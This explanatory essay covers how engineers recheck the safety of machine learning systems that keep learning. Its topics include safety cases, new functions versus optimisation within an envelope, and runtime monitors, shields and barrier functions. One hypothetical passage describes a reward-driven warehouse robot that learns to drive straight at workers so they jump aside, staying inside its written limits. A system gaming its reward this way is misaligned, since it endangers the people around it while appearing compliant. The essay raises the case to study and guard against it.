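# Rechecking the safety of machine learning systems that learn new behaviours

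## What does safety assurance establish, and why does it assume a fixed system?

Safety assurance is the work of showing that the risk of harm from a machine is low enough to accept. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (FAA, 2024) defines it to include every activity and document that helps to justify that conclusion. In regulated industries, the work leads up to an approval, in which someone examines an aircraft, a signalling system or a medical device and permits its use.

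Machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples, can keep changing after approval. A common argument in safety engineering is that engineers can still vouch for such a system if it only gets better at its work within limits they already understand, but must recheck its safety as it changes if it acquires new functions. A function here is a task the system performs, described by its effects on its surroundings and the conditions under which they occur. A recheck is any new evaluation of safety after the system has changed. No single paper seems to have introduced this argument. Parts of it appear in work on aircraft software, robotics and machine learning, and all of them depend on what an approval establishes.

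### From a hazard to a decision

The safety process starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers search systematically for ways a system could cause harm and estimate how severe and how likely each is. They derive safety requirements from these hazards and verify that the system meets them. They then set out their reasoning and evidence in a document called a safety case, which they give to whoever must decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

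*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the sequence for a component of a self-driving car that finds stop signs in camera images. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and enters a junction at speed. The engineers can use a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark to set a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. They divide this by the number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance to get the permissible probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures several frames of each sign, giving the car several chances to detect it, so the engineers convert the figure per sign into a figure per frame. They also calculate how far away the car must detect a sign in order to stop in time, based on its top speed and its worst braking on a bad road.

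The detector must therefore find a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct place, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. A second requirement keeps false detections below 1% per frame, because a car that brakes for a nonexistent sign may be hit from behind. Both requirements are safety properties, which state that a specified harmful event does not happen, or happens no more often than a stated rate.

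For verification, the engineers restate the requirements as a threshold on a standard measure of detector accuracy, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. They then test the finished model on images not used in its development. These images are weighted towards hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. Some evidence may also come from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a precise specification. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues combine tests and proof to find how much fog there can be before the detector's accuracy drops below the threshold.

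A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition. A simplified safety case for the detector would claim that it meets its safety requirements on the roads the car is intended for. The argument would be that the requirements cover the known hazards, the test images represent those roads, the model passes its tests on those images, and the car's computer reproduces the test bench results. The evidence would be the hazard analysis, the records of how the team gathered and labelled the images, the test scores, and the results of trials on the car's own hardware.

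The final step is a human decision. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) defines certification as the judgement that using a particular system in a particular setting poses an acceptable risk of harm. The paper adds that traditional certifiers want the software, its surroundings and all the supporting documents in their "final, completed forms".

Such a judgement holds only for the conditions that the evidence covers. A safety envelope is the set of states and actions within which engineers have shown a system to be acceptably safe. The stop-sign detector's envelope is limited by the top speed in the braking calculation, the kinds of road in the test images and the thickest fog in which the detector passed its tests. McDermid and colleagues start from an operational domain model, which describes the surroundings in which the developers intend the system to work safely. They think it unrealistic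 to assume that an autonomous system will always stay inside that domain, so the safety case must also cover how it enters and leaves the domain and what it does outside. A safety envelope covers the system's own actions as well as its surroundings.

### What a change can break

Rushby compresses the whole structure into one line:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system or its design, R is the requirement or claim, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions under which S satisfies R. The symbol ⊢ means "proves". For the detector, S is the trained model as installed in the car, R is the limits on missed and false detections, and the assumptions include a maximum speed, a maximum fog density and a camera comparable to the one that took the test images. Rushby wants the assumptions stated explicitly partly so that software can check them during operation, as a step towards what he calls runtime certification.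 Most of the evidence for a detector is statistical and does not prove that S satisfies R, but the conclusion still depends on S, R and the assumptions, so a change to any of them can invalidate it.

Assumptions can fail even when the software has not changed since it was certified. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements after the unit that supplies its motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure was designed on the assumption that at most one would be faulty. The autopilot then responded to what Rushby describes as essentially random inputs. Assumptions can also fail gradually, as the world changes over years while the software stays the same.

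R can be inadequate even if the system meets it. Rushby's example is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 with plenty of fuel aboard. Two computers shared the job of pumping fuel between tanks, and the one ranked as healthier took control. Its commands were correct, but a fault kept it from putting them on the data bus, so the pumps never received them. The backup systems stayed idle because the computers had not reported that both had failed. Rushby traces the incident to faulty requirements, so checking the computers against them would not have caught the problem. The stop-sign figure could have a similar flaw. If a tester reads the 95% as an average over all frames, a detector that misses one sign in twenty throughout the car's approach could still pass, and the car would drive through those junctions without stopping.

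Using a system can also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues report that assessors reopened the hazard analysis of a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis when it was already in clinical use. One newly recognised hazard was a correct diagnosis accompanied by a tissue map that marked too little of the tissue.

A result about a system S does not automatically apply to a modified system S′, and engineers apply this rule strictly, even to small modifications. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library than the one on the development machines, and the conversion stores the model's parameters at lower precision. Although nobody has retrained the model, Paterson and colleagues have the team rerun the verification on the car's hardware, because the lower precision may have reduced the model's accuracy.

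In all these cases, a change removes the justification for believing the system is safe, but the system may still be safe. Rushby points out that a violated assumption need not lead to failure, since it may not matter in the circumstances. Similarly, S′ may satisfy R even though nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Behaviour that comes from data

In conventional software a programmer writes the rules, but in supervised learning, the kind of machine learning behind the stop-sign detector, developers collect pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and each y is its correct label. They assume an unknown mapping f from inputs to correct labels and look for a mapping h that approximates it. Training adjusts the parameters of h to reduce the loss, a formula that measures how far the outputs of h are from the labels. The aim is generalisation,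 meaning that h should also give the right answer for inputs outside the collection. A single frame of high-definition video holds over six million values, so any collection of examples covers a tiny part of what the camera might record.

In this procedure, the data take the place of a detailed specification of what a stop sign looks like, so decisions about the data are decisions about what the system should do. Paterson and colleagues give several such decisions for their example. Labellers must draw the box around the entire sign even if a branch covers part of it. The team removes German road signs that a car in the United Kingdom will never encounter, and adds synthetic images of heavy rain because it is too rare in the collection.

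McDermid and colleagues say that machine learning defines a system's objectives only indirectly. The FAA describes the same difficulty in terms of tracing requirements. In a conventional design, an engineer can trace each low-level requirement to the one above it and explain the connection. This isn't possible with a learned component, because its lowest level is a neural network that does basic arithmetic with thousands of numerical weights, and no one can match a given weight to a given requirement.

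So R may be quite explicit at the top level (95% of frames, 80 metres) while much of the detail below that level exists only in the training examples. New training data change S, and may also change what the developers in effect require of it, even though nobody has edited a requirement.

### Frozen models, offline updates and online learning

How much trouble this causes depends on when the system learns. A frozen model keeps the parameters it had at the end of training. In an offline update, developers train and check a change separately from the system in use, then install it as a new version. Online learning changes the system while it is in use. The FAA mainly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation. It avoids the words "offline" and "online" because readers might think they refer to an internet connection.

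A frozen model fits the traditional process tolerably well. There is one S, assessors examine it once, and monitoring afterwards looks for failures of the assumptions or gaps in R. Offline updates produce a series S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, and the FAA subjects each new version to safety assurance. It acknowledges the cost, which is that the time needed to assure a version limits how often a developer can release one. Paterson and colleagues likewise apply their deployment checks to every later update as well as to the first installation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes configuration control in its account of AI assurance, meaning that the developer keeps track of exactly which version is in service. (What the law demands when the version changes differs by sector.)

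A system that learns online may change too quickly for anyone to examine a single version. The FAA concludes that qualifying each version is impossible and that assurance must address the learning itself, which it regards as a subject for research. It also warns that such a system may adapt in ways that make it worse.

Certifying systems that learn was already a problem before the current generation of neural networks. Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* contrasts conventional flight controls, whose fault-free behaviour engineers fully know at certification, with adaptive controls, which learn some of their behaviour in flight. The requirements for a fully adaptive system are deliberately incomplete, but DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, called for complete requirements. Rushby saw no clear way for an adaptive system to comply.

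### Does learning invalidate a certificate?

In *Autonomous Systems and Safety* (2017), the engineer Alan Winfield wrote that there is a very good reason aircraft autopilots do not learn. Assurance methods assume that the certified system will never change, he argued, but a learning system changes its behaviour by definition, so any certificate is void once the system has learned something. He still considered assuring a learning system "hard but not intractable".

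A reader objected that an aircraft doesn't have to learn in flight. The developers could freeze the network for release, collect flight data, then retrain the network and test it before the next release. Winfield agreed that this solves the learning problem, although it leaves what he calls the black box problem, that people cannot see why a neural network decides as it does. His claim is therefore best read as applying to online learning, and not to frozen models or to offline updates that are each rechecked.

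Even for online learning, Winfield's conclusion may not follow "by definition". A certified autopilot behaves differently in calm air and in a storm without losing its certificate, because the certificate covers every behaviour that a fixed mapping from inputs to actions produces inside the envelope. Online learning changes that mapping, so Winfield's conclusion follows if the certificate covers only one mapping.

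A certificate could cover a range of systems. In Rushby's notation, assessors would replace the single S with a set of systems that learning might produce, and show that A₁, …, Aₙ, S′ ⊢ R holds for every S′ in the set. The certificate would then remain valid during learning as long as the system stayed in the set and R still covered the hazards. The assessors would have to describe the set before learning starts, establish R for members that nobody has built yet, and have good reason to believe that learning cannot take the system outside the set. Whether they can do so depends a good deal on what the system learns, especially whether it is improving at a task they have already analysed or learning one they have not.

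## How does learning a new function differ from optimising within a known envelope?

Suppose a robot carries goods around a warehouse and can detect a person or an obstacle in its path from 4 m away, so it has 4 m in which to stop. It takes 0.2 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². At a speed v it covers 0.2v metres before the brakes act and v²/(2 × 2) metres while braking, so its highest safe speed satisfies

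0.2v + v²/4 = 4

The solution is v ≈ 3.62 m/s, and the engineers write a speed limit of about 3.6 m/s into the safety case.

The robot then optimises within a known envelope by learning from its deliveries. It learns that it can take the long aisles at 3.5 m/s and that slowing to 2 m/s before a busy corner saves time overall. None of the speeds it learns is above the limit, so the stopping calculation still holds, and the engineers don't need to know in advance which speeds the robot will use.

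Later the robot learns to tow a cart, and the extra weight reduces its braking rate to only 1 m/s². From 3.62 m/s it now needs about 7.3 m to stop, and it would still be moving at more than 2.5 m/s when it reached a person standing 4 m away. Solving 0.2v + v²/2 = 4 gives a new limit of about 2.6 m/s. Towing is a new function that alters a known hazard. The engineers had already listed collision with something ahead, so they can repair that part of the safety case by measuring the new braking rate and repeating one calculation.

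The cart can also swing into someone standing beside the robot's path. The engineers didn't list this hazard, because the robot had nothing behind it when they did their analysis. Lowering the limit to 2.6 m/s does not deal with it, since the robot may stop in time for everything ahead while the cart still hits a person at the side. Here the new function adds a hazard. Somebody has to notice it, estimate how bad it is, decide what to require (slower turns, wider clearances, a sensor on the cart) and verify the result. Until they do, the robot can pass every existing test, because none of them covers a swinging cart.

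A new hazard also adds to the total risk, even if it meets the safety target set for each hazard. *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (Harper, 2000) explains where the usual target for catastrophic failures in large aircraft comes from. European guidance started from a rate of about one fatal accident per million flying hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. It then assumed that a new design has about a hundred failure conditions that could cause such an accident, so each condition may occur at a rate of at most (10⁻⁶ × 0.1)/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flying hour. If learned functions added another hundred such conditions, the total rate would double even if each one met the target.

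Harper noticed that this calculation also assumes that pilots manage everything between the aircraft and its surroundings, while the systems only pass on the pilots' commands. Automatic systems that issue commands themselves have taken over a function from people, so they can cause failures that once only a pilot or an air traffic controller could cause.

### The argument in five premises

Harper was responding to a debate on a mailing list for safety engineers. A contributor named Ken Frith had started it by asking how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for something that is able to change itself as it learns. The argument that answers him runs as follows:

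1. A safety approval covers only the functions and hazards that engineers have analysed.
2. A new function can bring hazards from outside that set.
3. Each new function therefore needs the whole safety process again, from hazard analysis to the decision to accept the risk.
4. If a system learns functions faster than people can carry out that process, the process must run automatically from end to end.
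5. Nobody can yet automate it from end to end.

It follows that nobody can assure such a system while it goes on learning at that speed.

Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, come closest to stating the argument in one place. They discuss factory robots that learn a task by watching a worker do it. The International Organization for Standardization was then preparing a technical specification, TS 15066, for robots that work beside people. Under its approach, experts identify the hazards of each task that the robot and the worker share, and use them to set values such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance. They can do this only if the hardware, software, workplace and task description are final before anyone uses the robot. A new task that a worker teaches the robot on the spot does not meet this condition, so Eder and colleagues conclude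 that each newly learnt task needs its own safety assurance.

They add that the learning process also needs assurance, which the five premises leave out. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns which to prefer from a score called a reward. It has to try undesirable actions to learn that they are undesirable, and in a shared workplace it does so next to a person. The warehouse robot would have to practise towing before it could tow well, and its worst swings would probably come early.

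The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is less secure than it looks. A new function *can* bring hazards, but many will not. A robot that learns to read a second kind of shelf label, for example, probably doesn't need a new safety case. The step has some support, because nobody can tell which new functions are harmless without looking for hazards. But this search is only the start of the safety process, and if engineers find no hazards, they may have little reason to repeat the rest.

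Premise 4 depends on whether a particular machine learns faster than its safety can be assured. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, expect machine learning to outpace safety assurance almost always, but their prediction is about the two fields of engineering, not individual machines. Safety assurance can keep up with a robot that learns one new task a year, but it might well fall behind a thousand robots that pool what they have learned every night.

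The argument has persuaded at least some aviation specialists that the question is settled for now. In *AI and safety*, a message to another safety mailing list, Ladkin (2018) pointed to airworthiness rules that require developers to show risks as low as the 10⁻⁹ in Harper's calculation. He thinks they cannot do this for a network that continues to train dynamically.

### Ways out of the argument

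Developers can slow the learning to a pace that people can follow, as offline updates do. Premise 4, that the system learns faster than people can recheck it, then no longer holds. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, mention a stricter version, in which a network learns during development but not in use, and warn that it could constrain the network's performance too much. Restricting learning also makes a teachable factory robot less useful, because its appeal is that a worker can give it a new task without sending for an expert.

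Developers can also restrict what the system is able to learn. Premise 2 may still be true of new functions, but it poses no problem if the system never acquires one. A warehouse robot that can only learn which speed to choose between zero and 3.6 m/s will not learn to tow. Bragg and Habli think some analysis may be possible when learning is limited in prescribed ways. But they point out that the limits reflect the engineers' idea of what is safe, which may be too pessimistic, and that they may prevent the system from discovering a safer way to act.

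Bragg and Habli compare this with a child who learns from pain not to touch a hot surface. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the child is the one who gets burned, whereas a robot's mistake may hurt a bystander. Bragg and Habli suggest letting the system make its mistakes in simulation, but accept that the simulation will differ from the real world. For example, a robot that has practised with simulated carts may not have encountered one with a sticking wheel.

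Anyone who argues for a partial recheck rejects premise 3, since a partial recheck repeats only the steps that the change affects. For the towing robot, engineers could measure the brakes, recalculate the speed limit and leave the rest of the safety case alone. They would then have dealt with the altered hazard but missed the swinging cart. Engineers who do a partial recheck therefore have to support a further safety claim, that the change doesn't affect the parts they left out.

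The most ambitious way out is to prove a limit that holds whatever the system learns. This denies premise 1, because the approval would then cover functions that nobody has analysed. A separate component might keep the robot's speed low enough for it to stop in time, whatever task it was doing. Eder and colleagues see an advantage in checking during use, which is that the component needs to examine only the behaviour the robot is adopting at that moment, out of a huge number of possible behaviours. But a limit protects only against the hazards for which the engineers chose it. The speed limiter would also need to know that the robot was now braking at 1 m/s², and a limiter built around the old figure would permit a collision. (Whether engineers can enforce a limit throughout learning is a separate problem.)

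Harper's advice to engineers who faced the problem in 2000 drew on suggestions from the mailing list and was much more restrictive. He advised them to redesign the system without the AI component. If the customer refused, they should use conventional components to isolate the AI or block its dangerous outputs, based on an ordinary hazard analysis. If that was also impossible, they should withdraw from the project. Blocking dangerous outputs is an early version of the limit that holds regardless of what the system learns. Harper meant the advice for systems being built at the time, and he thought research might change it in a decade or more.

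One could also deny premise 5 and hope for complete automation. Bragg and Habli raise the idea of a learning system that produces its own safety argument and evidence, but they call it "highly contentious". People still do most of the work of finding hazards that nobody has described.

### An early attempt to keep learning within bounds

Between 2003 and 2007, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York worked out how to restrict what a neural network can learn. Industry already used neural networks in safety-related work, but mostly to give advice, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for letting them make decisions. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* sets four requirements for such an argument. The network must represent the intended function, or a safe part of it. Its behaviour must remain predictable and repeatable as it learns. It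 must tolerate faulty inputs and must not produce hazardous outputs.

Repeatability is the requirement that concerns learning most directly. If the network gave a valid output for some input before it learned something new, its output for that input must still be valid afterwards. An ordinary neural network cannot guarantee this, because adjusting its weights to improve one response can damage another, and engineers cannot easily see which responses are affected.

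Kurd and Kelly therefore chose a network that represents its behaviour as fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule for an engine might read "if the shaft speed is high, reduce the fuel flow slightly". A speed can be high to different degrees, so one speed might score 0.2 and a faster one 0.9. The network weights each rule by how well it fits the current readings, then combines the results into a single output. People can read each rule and ask what would happen if it were wrong. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, Kurd and Kelly (2007) named this network, whose constraints come from hazard analysis, the "safety critical artificial neural network", or SCANN.

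Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, describe how engineers would build a safety-critical neural network. Specialists first write down the rules they know, which may be incomplete. The engineers turn these rules into a network and train it. At this stage learning may add rules as well as change them. Between rounds of training the engineers extract the rules, check them for hazards, and either correct a rule by hand or prepare new training data to improve what the network learns.

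When the engineers are satisfied, they carry out another hazard analysis to decide how far learning may alter each rule, and build those limits into the network. From then on, including after approval, the network can adjust its existing rules within the limits but cannot add any. In the terms used for the warehouse robot, the engineers allow new functions while they can still inspect them, and allow only optimisation once the system is in service.

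*Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applied the method to a jet engine. A controller that adapts as the engine wears can save money compared with a fixed one. The main danger is surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow through the engine that can stop it producing thrust or destroy it. Engineers protect against surge by keeping the engine a margin away from the point where the airflow becomes unstable. Within the SCANN, bounds derived by hand keep the controller's output inside a region that avoids the failures the analysis identified.

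The 2005 results come from a simulation tool and a model of an engine. They support the claim that a network can adapt within bounds and still perform usefully in simulation, but they do not establish that the bounds were right for a real engine or that the hazard analysis behind them had found every hazard.

In a later paper, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of these bounds. The bounds are fixed for a single, predefined set of operating conditions. If the turbine blades suddenly wear or overheat far more than expected, the bounds may immediately become invalid, along with the assurance based on them. Engineers also find it impractical to work out bounds for a controller with several inputs. They cannot treat each adaptive controller separately either, because the controllers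 for fuel flow, guide vanes and nozzle all act on the same engine.

The right bound can depend heavily on circumstances. In one of their examples, the objective is a surge margin of 6.6% in normal flight, but 1% when the aircraft must climb or turn hard to avoid a collision, because losing the engine is then a smaller danger than having too little thrust. The controller has the same job in both cases, but a fixed bound of 6.6% could keep it from delivering the thrust needed to avoid the collision.

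Kurd and colleagues propose a system that would estimate the current risks and choose new bounds in flight, but their safety argument still requires a known and "intentionally complete" list of hazards. The proposal could therefore help with a change like the towing robot's weaker brakes, where the hazard is on the list and only its size has changed. It would not help with the swinging cart, because that hazard is not on the list.

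### What counts as the same function?

So far the distinction has relied on the intuition that going faster is the same function and towing is a new one. Engineers who want to allow optimisation but forbid new functions need a test that works in less obvious cases.

Kurd and Kelly describe a network's function as the mapping from its inputs to its outputs. Taken strictly, this definition counts almost all learning as learning a new function, because learning that changes no output achieves nothing. A looser definition considers only which inputs and outputs the system has. By that test, towing isn't new if the robot uses the same cameras and sends the same kinds of command to the same motors as before. Both definitions describe the software, but the hazards arise from what the commands do in the warehouse.

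Defining a function by its task is more natural, but then whether a robot has learned a new function depends on how precisely the task is described. Towing is a new function if the task is "carry one box on the robot's own platform", but not if it is "move goods from the store to the loading bay". Even an exact description of the goal may leave out something dangerous, such as how the robot moves. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned from a human demonstration to swing a pendulum upright. It achieved the same goal, but its hand moved quite differently from the person's because it was a different kind of hand and gripped the pendulum differently. They conclude that an assessment of the demonstrated motion may not hold for the learned motion, and that engineers may need to repeat the assessment.

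For safety purposes, it is best to count a function as the same if the existing list of hazards is still complete and the estimates of their likelihood and severity still hold. Bragg and Habli base their outline of a safety case on a similar idea. Each time the system learns, it must either change its behaviour without introducing new hazardous behaviour or enter a safe state with reduced abilities. They leave open what evidence would support the claim that a change is safe in this sense.

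This definition is circular in practice. Engineers want to know whether a change is a new function so that they can decide whether to repeat the hazard analysis, but they have to repeat the analysis to find out. They can partly avoid this problem by writing down the original analysis's assumptions and checking those instead. For the warehouse robot, the assumptions might be that it brakes at 2 m/s² or better and that nothing extends beyond its own frame. Both are easy to check, and towing violates both. The method fails if the relevant assumption seemed too obvious to write down, as "nothing extends beyond the frame" could easily have seemed before anyone thought of a cart.

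Learning can also violate an unwritten assumption while the task stays the same. Suppose the robot earns a reward for each delivery and learns that workers jump aside if it drives straight at them without slowing. It never exceeds 3.6 m/s and can always stop within 4 m, so it remains inside the envelope as written, but workers sometimes jump into the path of a forklift truck. The engineers had assumed that the robot would give way to people, but neither the speed limit nor the reward requires it to. An optimiser searches for whatever strategy earns the most reward, including strategies its designers did not think of.

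Bragg and Habli give AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, as an example of learning that went beyond what its developers could follow. The developers could not explain many of its moves, even though its task had not changed. The surprising moves did no harm, because a Go player can do little besides place stones on a board. The case is good evidence that optimisation can produce unforeseen strategies, but it doesn't show how often they are dangerous. Bragg and Habli point out that some may even be safer than anything people had planned.

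Whether optimisation is safe thus depends on how the engineers justified the envelope. If they showed that *every* way of driving below 3.6 m/s is acceptable, their justification covers what the robot discovered about the workers. If they considered only the ways of driving they expected, it does not, and staying below the limit is little evidence that the new behaviour is safe.

Many small changes can add up to a change that nobody would have accepted in one step. Suppose a robot gradually learns to carry heavier loads, and each update reduces its braking deceleration by 3%. After the first update, its stopping distance from 3.62 m/s rises from 4 m to about 4.1 m. A check that compares each version with the previous one and tolerates an extra 20 cm would pass 16 updates in a row, by which time the robot would need about 6.5 m to stop. With the same tolerance, comparing each version with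 the original 4 m would catch the second update.

Engineers who compare a changed robot with the original can still miss a danger if they examine the changes one at a time. A robot on a flat floor tips over in a bend when its sideways acceleration, v²/r, is greater than gb/h, where v is its speed, r is the radius of the bend, g is 9.8 m/s², b is half the distance between its wheels and h is the height of its centre of gravity. If b = 0.3 m, h = 0.5 m and r = 1.5 m, the limit is 5.9 m/s², and the robot reaches only 2.7 m/s² at its usual speed of 2 m/s. If it learns to take the bend at 2.5 m/s, it reaches 4.2 m/s² and stays upright. If it instead learns to stack boxes higher, so that h rises to 0.8 m, the limit falls to 3.7 m/s², and it still stays upright at its usual speed. If it does both, it reaches 4.2 m/s² and falls over. Engineers who tested each change separately on the original robot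 would approve both, so they need to test the two together.

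## Can a fixed safety envelope hold while the system keeps learning?

Engineers would not have to test every combination of learned changes if a separate mechanism kept the system inside its safety envelope whatever it learned. They would prove once that the mechanism works, and the system could keep learning without being rechecked. The central part of this mechanism is a runtime monitor, a component that observes the system in use and intervenes when the system is about to cross a stated limit.

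Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. A train at position x with speed v, whose brakes slow it at a rate B, can still stop in time if

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

At 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s², it needs 200 m. In the simplest version, the controller decides every T seconds whether to brake or to accelerate at a rate A. Accelerating uses up track and leaves the train going faster, so the monitor permits it only if

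x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

With T = 1 s and A = 0.5 m/s², the train needs about 230 m. If it has less, the monitor applies the brakes whatever the controller has chosen.

The proof works by induction. If the first inequality is true at one decision, every permitted action keeps it true until the next decision, so it always remains true. Neither inequality has a term for how the controller chooses, so the proof holds for any controller, including one that is still learning. It is a proof about the train and its brakes. (Proving something about the learned model itself is a different approach.)

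### Switching to a trusted backup

The Simplex architecture is a general form of this arrangement. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and recoverable if the backup can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. A train doing 20 m/s that is 150 m short of e, the point it must not pass, is in an admissible state. But the state is not recoverable, because the train needs 200 m to stop.

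The decision module therefore has to switch before the system leaves the recoverable set. A common method is to shrink that set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between decisions, then switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. Once the system has recovered, the module can return control to the learner.

The backup can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll and pull-up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studies a six-rotor drone whose backup cuts the motors and opens a parachute. The drone can switch to this backup only once per flight, so switching too early ruins the mission, and switching too late lets the drone leave its envelope.

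Lazarus and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to learn a rule for when to open the parachute. The penalty was 1 for leaving the envelope and α for opening the parachute, so a larger α made the module less likely to open it. They restricted the rule to a linear formula because a neural network would be hard to verify. The learned rule consistently outperformed a hand-designed one. This is evidence that it is a good compromise, but it does not prove that the module always switches in time.

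Working out the recoverable set is often the hardest part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026) describes the usual shortcut of approximating the set with a fixed ellipsoid. Software can check very quickly whether a state lies inside an ellipsoid, but for systems with complicated dynamics the shape leaves out many states from which the backup could recover. The module then takes control from the learner even when the learner's actions are not dangerous.

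Engineers can avoid describing the whole set if the computer has time to simulate the backup during use. Before each step, the computer calculates the path the backup would follow after that step. If the path is safe, the computer stores it and the learner keeps control. Otherwise, the system follows the last safe path stored. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the backup, so even the backup can be a neural network. In their case study, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands to groups of F-16 aircraft, but the architecture prevented collisions.

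*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) applies the idea to plants that already have a working control system. Engineers add a learning controller and a monitor, and keep the old controller as the backup. They must then show that the monitor hands over control in time, that the old controller can then avoid an unsafe state, and that neither the monitor nor the AI can stop it from doing so. Winther and Fredriksen treat the AI as a black box, so their method doesn't depend on whether the AI keeps learning. They accept that the method may not suit a process that changes state faster than the monitor can switch controllers.

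### Shielding a reinforcement learner

Because a reinforcement learner learns by trial and error, it needs protection during training as well as afterwards. A shield is a component that prevents it from taking unsafe actions. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes pre-shields, which offer the learner only safe actions, from post-shields, which check the action the learner chooses and replace it if it is unsafe.

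Software can compute a shield from a precise safety requirement and a model of the environment by treating safety as a game against the environment. Suppose a drone inspects a straight pipeline, and each kilometre of flight uses one unit of battery, or two in a headwind. The requirement is that the battery never runs out away from the dock. The software first deletes the states in which the battery has already run out away from the dock. It then deletes each state in which every available action could lead to a deleted state if there is a headwind, and repeats this step until no more states can be deleted.

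In this example, a drone d kilometres from the dock needs at least 2d units to be sure of getting home. If it is 3 km out with 8 units, flying another kilometre could leave it 4 km out with 6 units, when it might need 8 to return. The shield therefore blocks that move, but would allow it if the drone had 10 units. A shield built this way blocks only actions that could eventually make a violation unavoidable, so it leaves the learner as much freedom as the requirement allows.

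*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that the shield does not depend on the details of the learning algorithm. In its experiments, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned better. This is plausible when the model of the environment is accurate, because the learner does not waste time on disastrous actions.

The method needs more computation and memory as the number of states grows, because the software must analyse and store the safe actions for each one. The software can reduce this work by looking only a limited number of steps ahead. Könighofer and colleagues report that researchers did this for 31 Atari games with 43 safety properties and produced the safest game-playing agents available at the time. A shield can also calculate the probability that each action will lead to a violation and block actions above a threshold,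 which gives the system more freedom but no longer guarantees that it will avoid violations. For systems with continuous motion, no algorithm can compute the least restrictive shield in every case, so engineers have to use simpler models or accept a shield that blocks some safe actions.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function deals with continuous motion by limiting how quickly the system may approach the edge of its envelope. The engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. They then require every control action to satisfy

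ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. When it is zero, it may not fall at all. h qualifies as a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one available action that satisfies the inequality. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, show that a system that starts in the safe set and obeys such a condition stays there.

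For the train, h can be the spare distance, e − x − v²/(2B). If the controller chooses an acceleration u, then ḣ = −v(1 + u/B), and the inequality becomes

u ≤ B(αh/v − 1)

If α = 0.2 per second, and the train is again doing 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s², it may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² when it has 150 m to spare. It may hold its speed with 100 m to spare, must brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder with 50 m, and must brake fully with none. The constraint tightens gradually, whereas Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another.

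At each moment, the computer solves a small optimisation problem to find the best action that satisfies the inequality. For a learning system, "best" can mean closest to the one the learner proposed. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) lists applications to cars, quadrotors, walking robots and groups of robots.

### What the proofs take for granted

All three methods remove the learner from the proof, but they need other things to be true.

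| Method | Environment | Sensors | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The system moves as the model used to find the recoverable set predicts | Errors in the measured state are smaller than the switching margin | The backup works from every recoverable state, or the computer checks its path before each step |
| Shield | The model includes every event that affects safety | The measurements identify the correct state in the model | Every permitted state has at least one safe action |
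| Control barrier function | The equations of motion are correct, or their error has a known bound | The computer can calculate h accurately | The brakes or motors are strong enough to satisfy the inequality |

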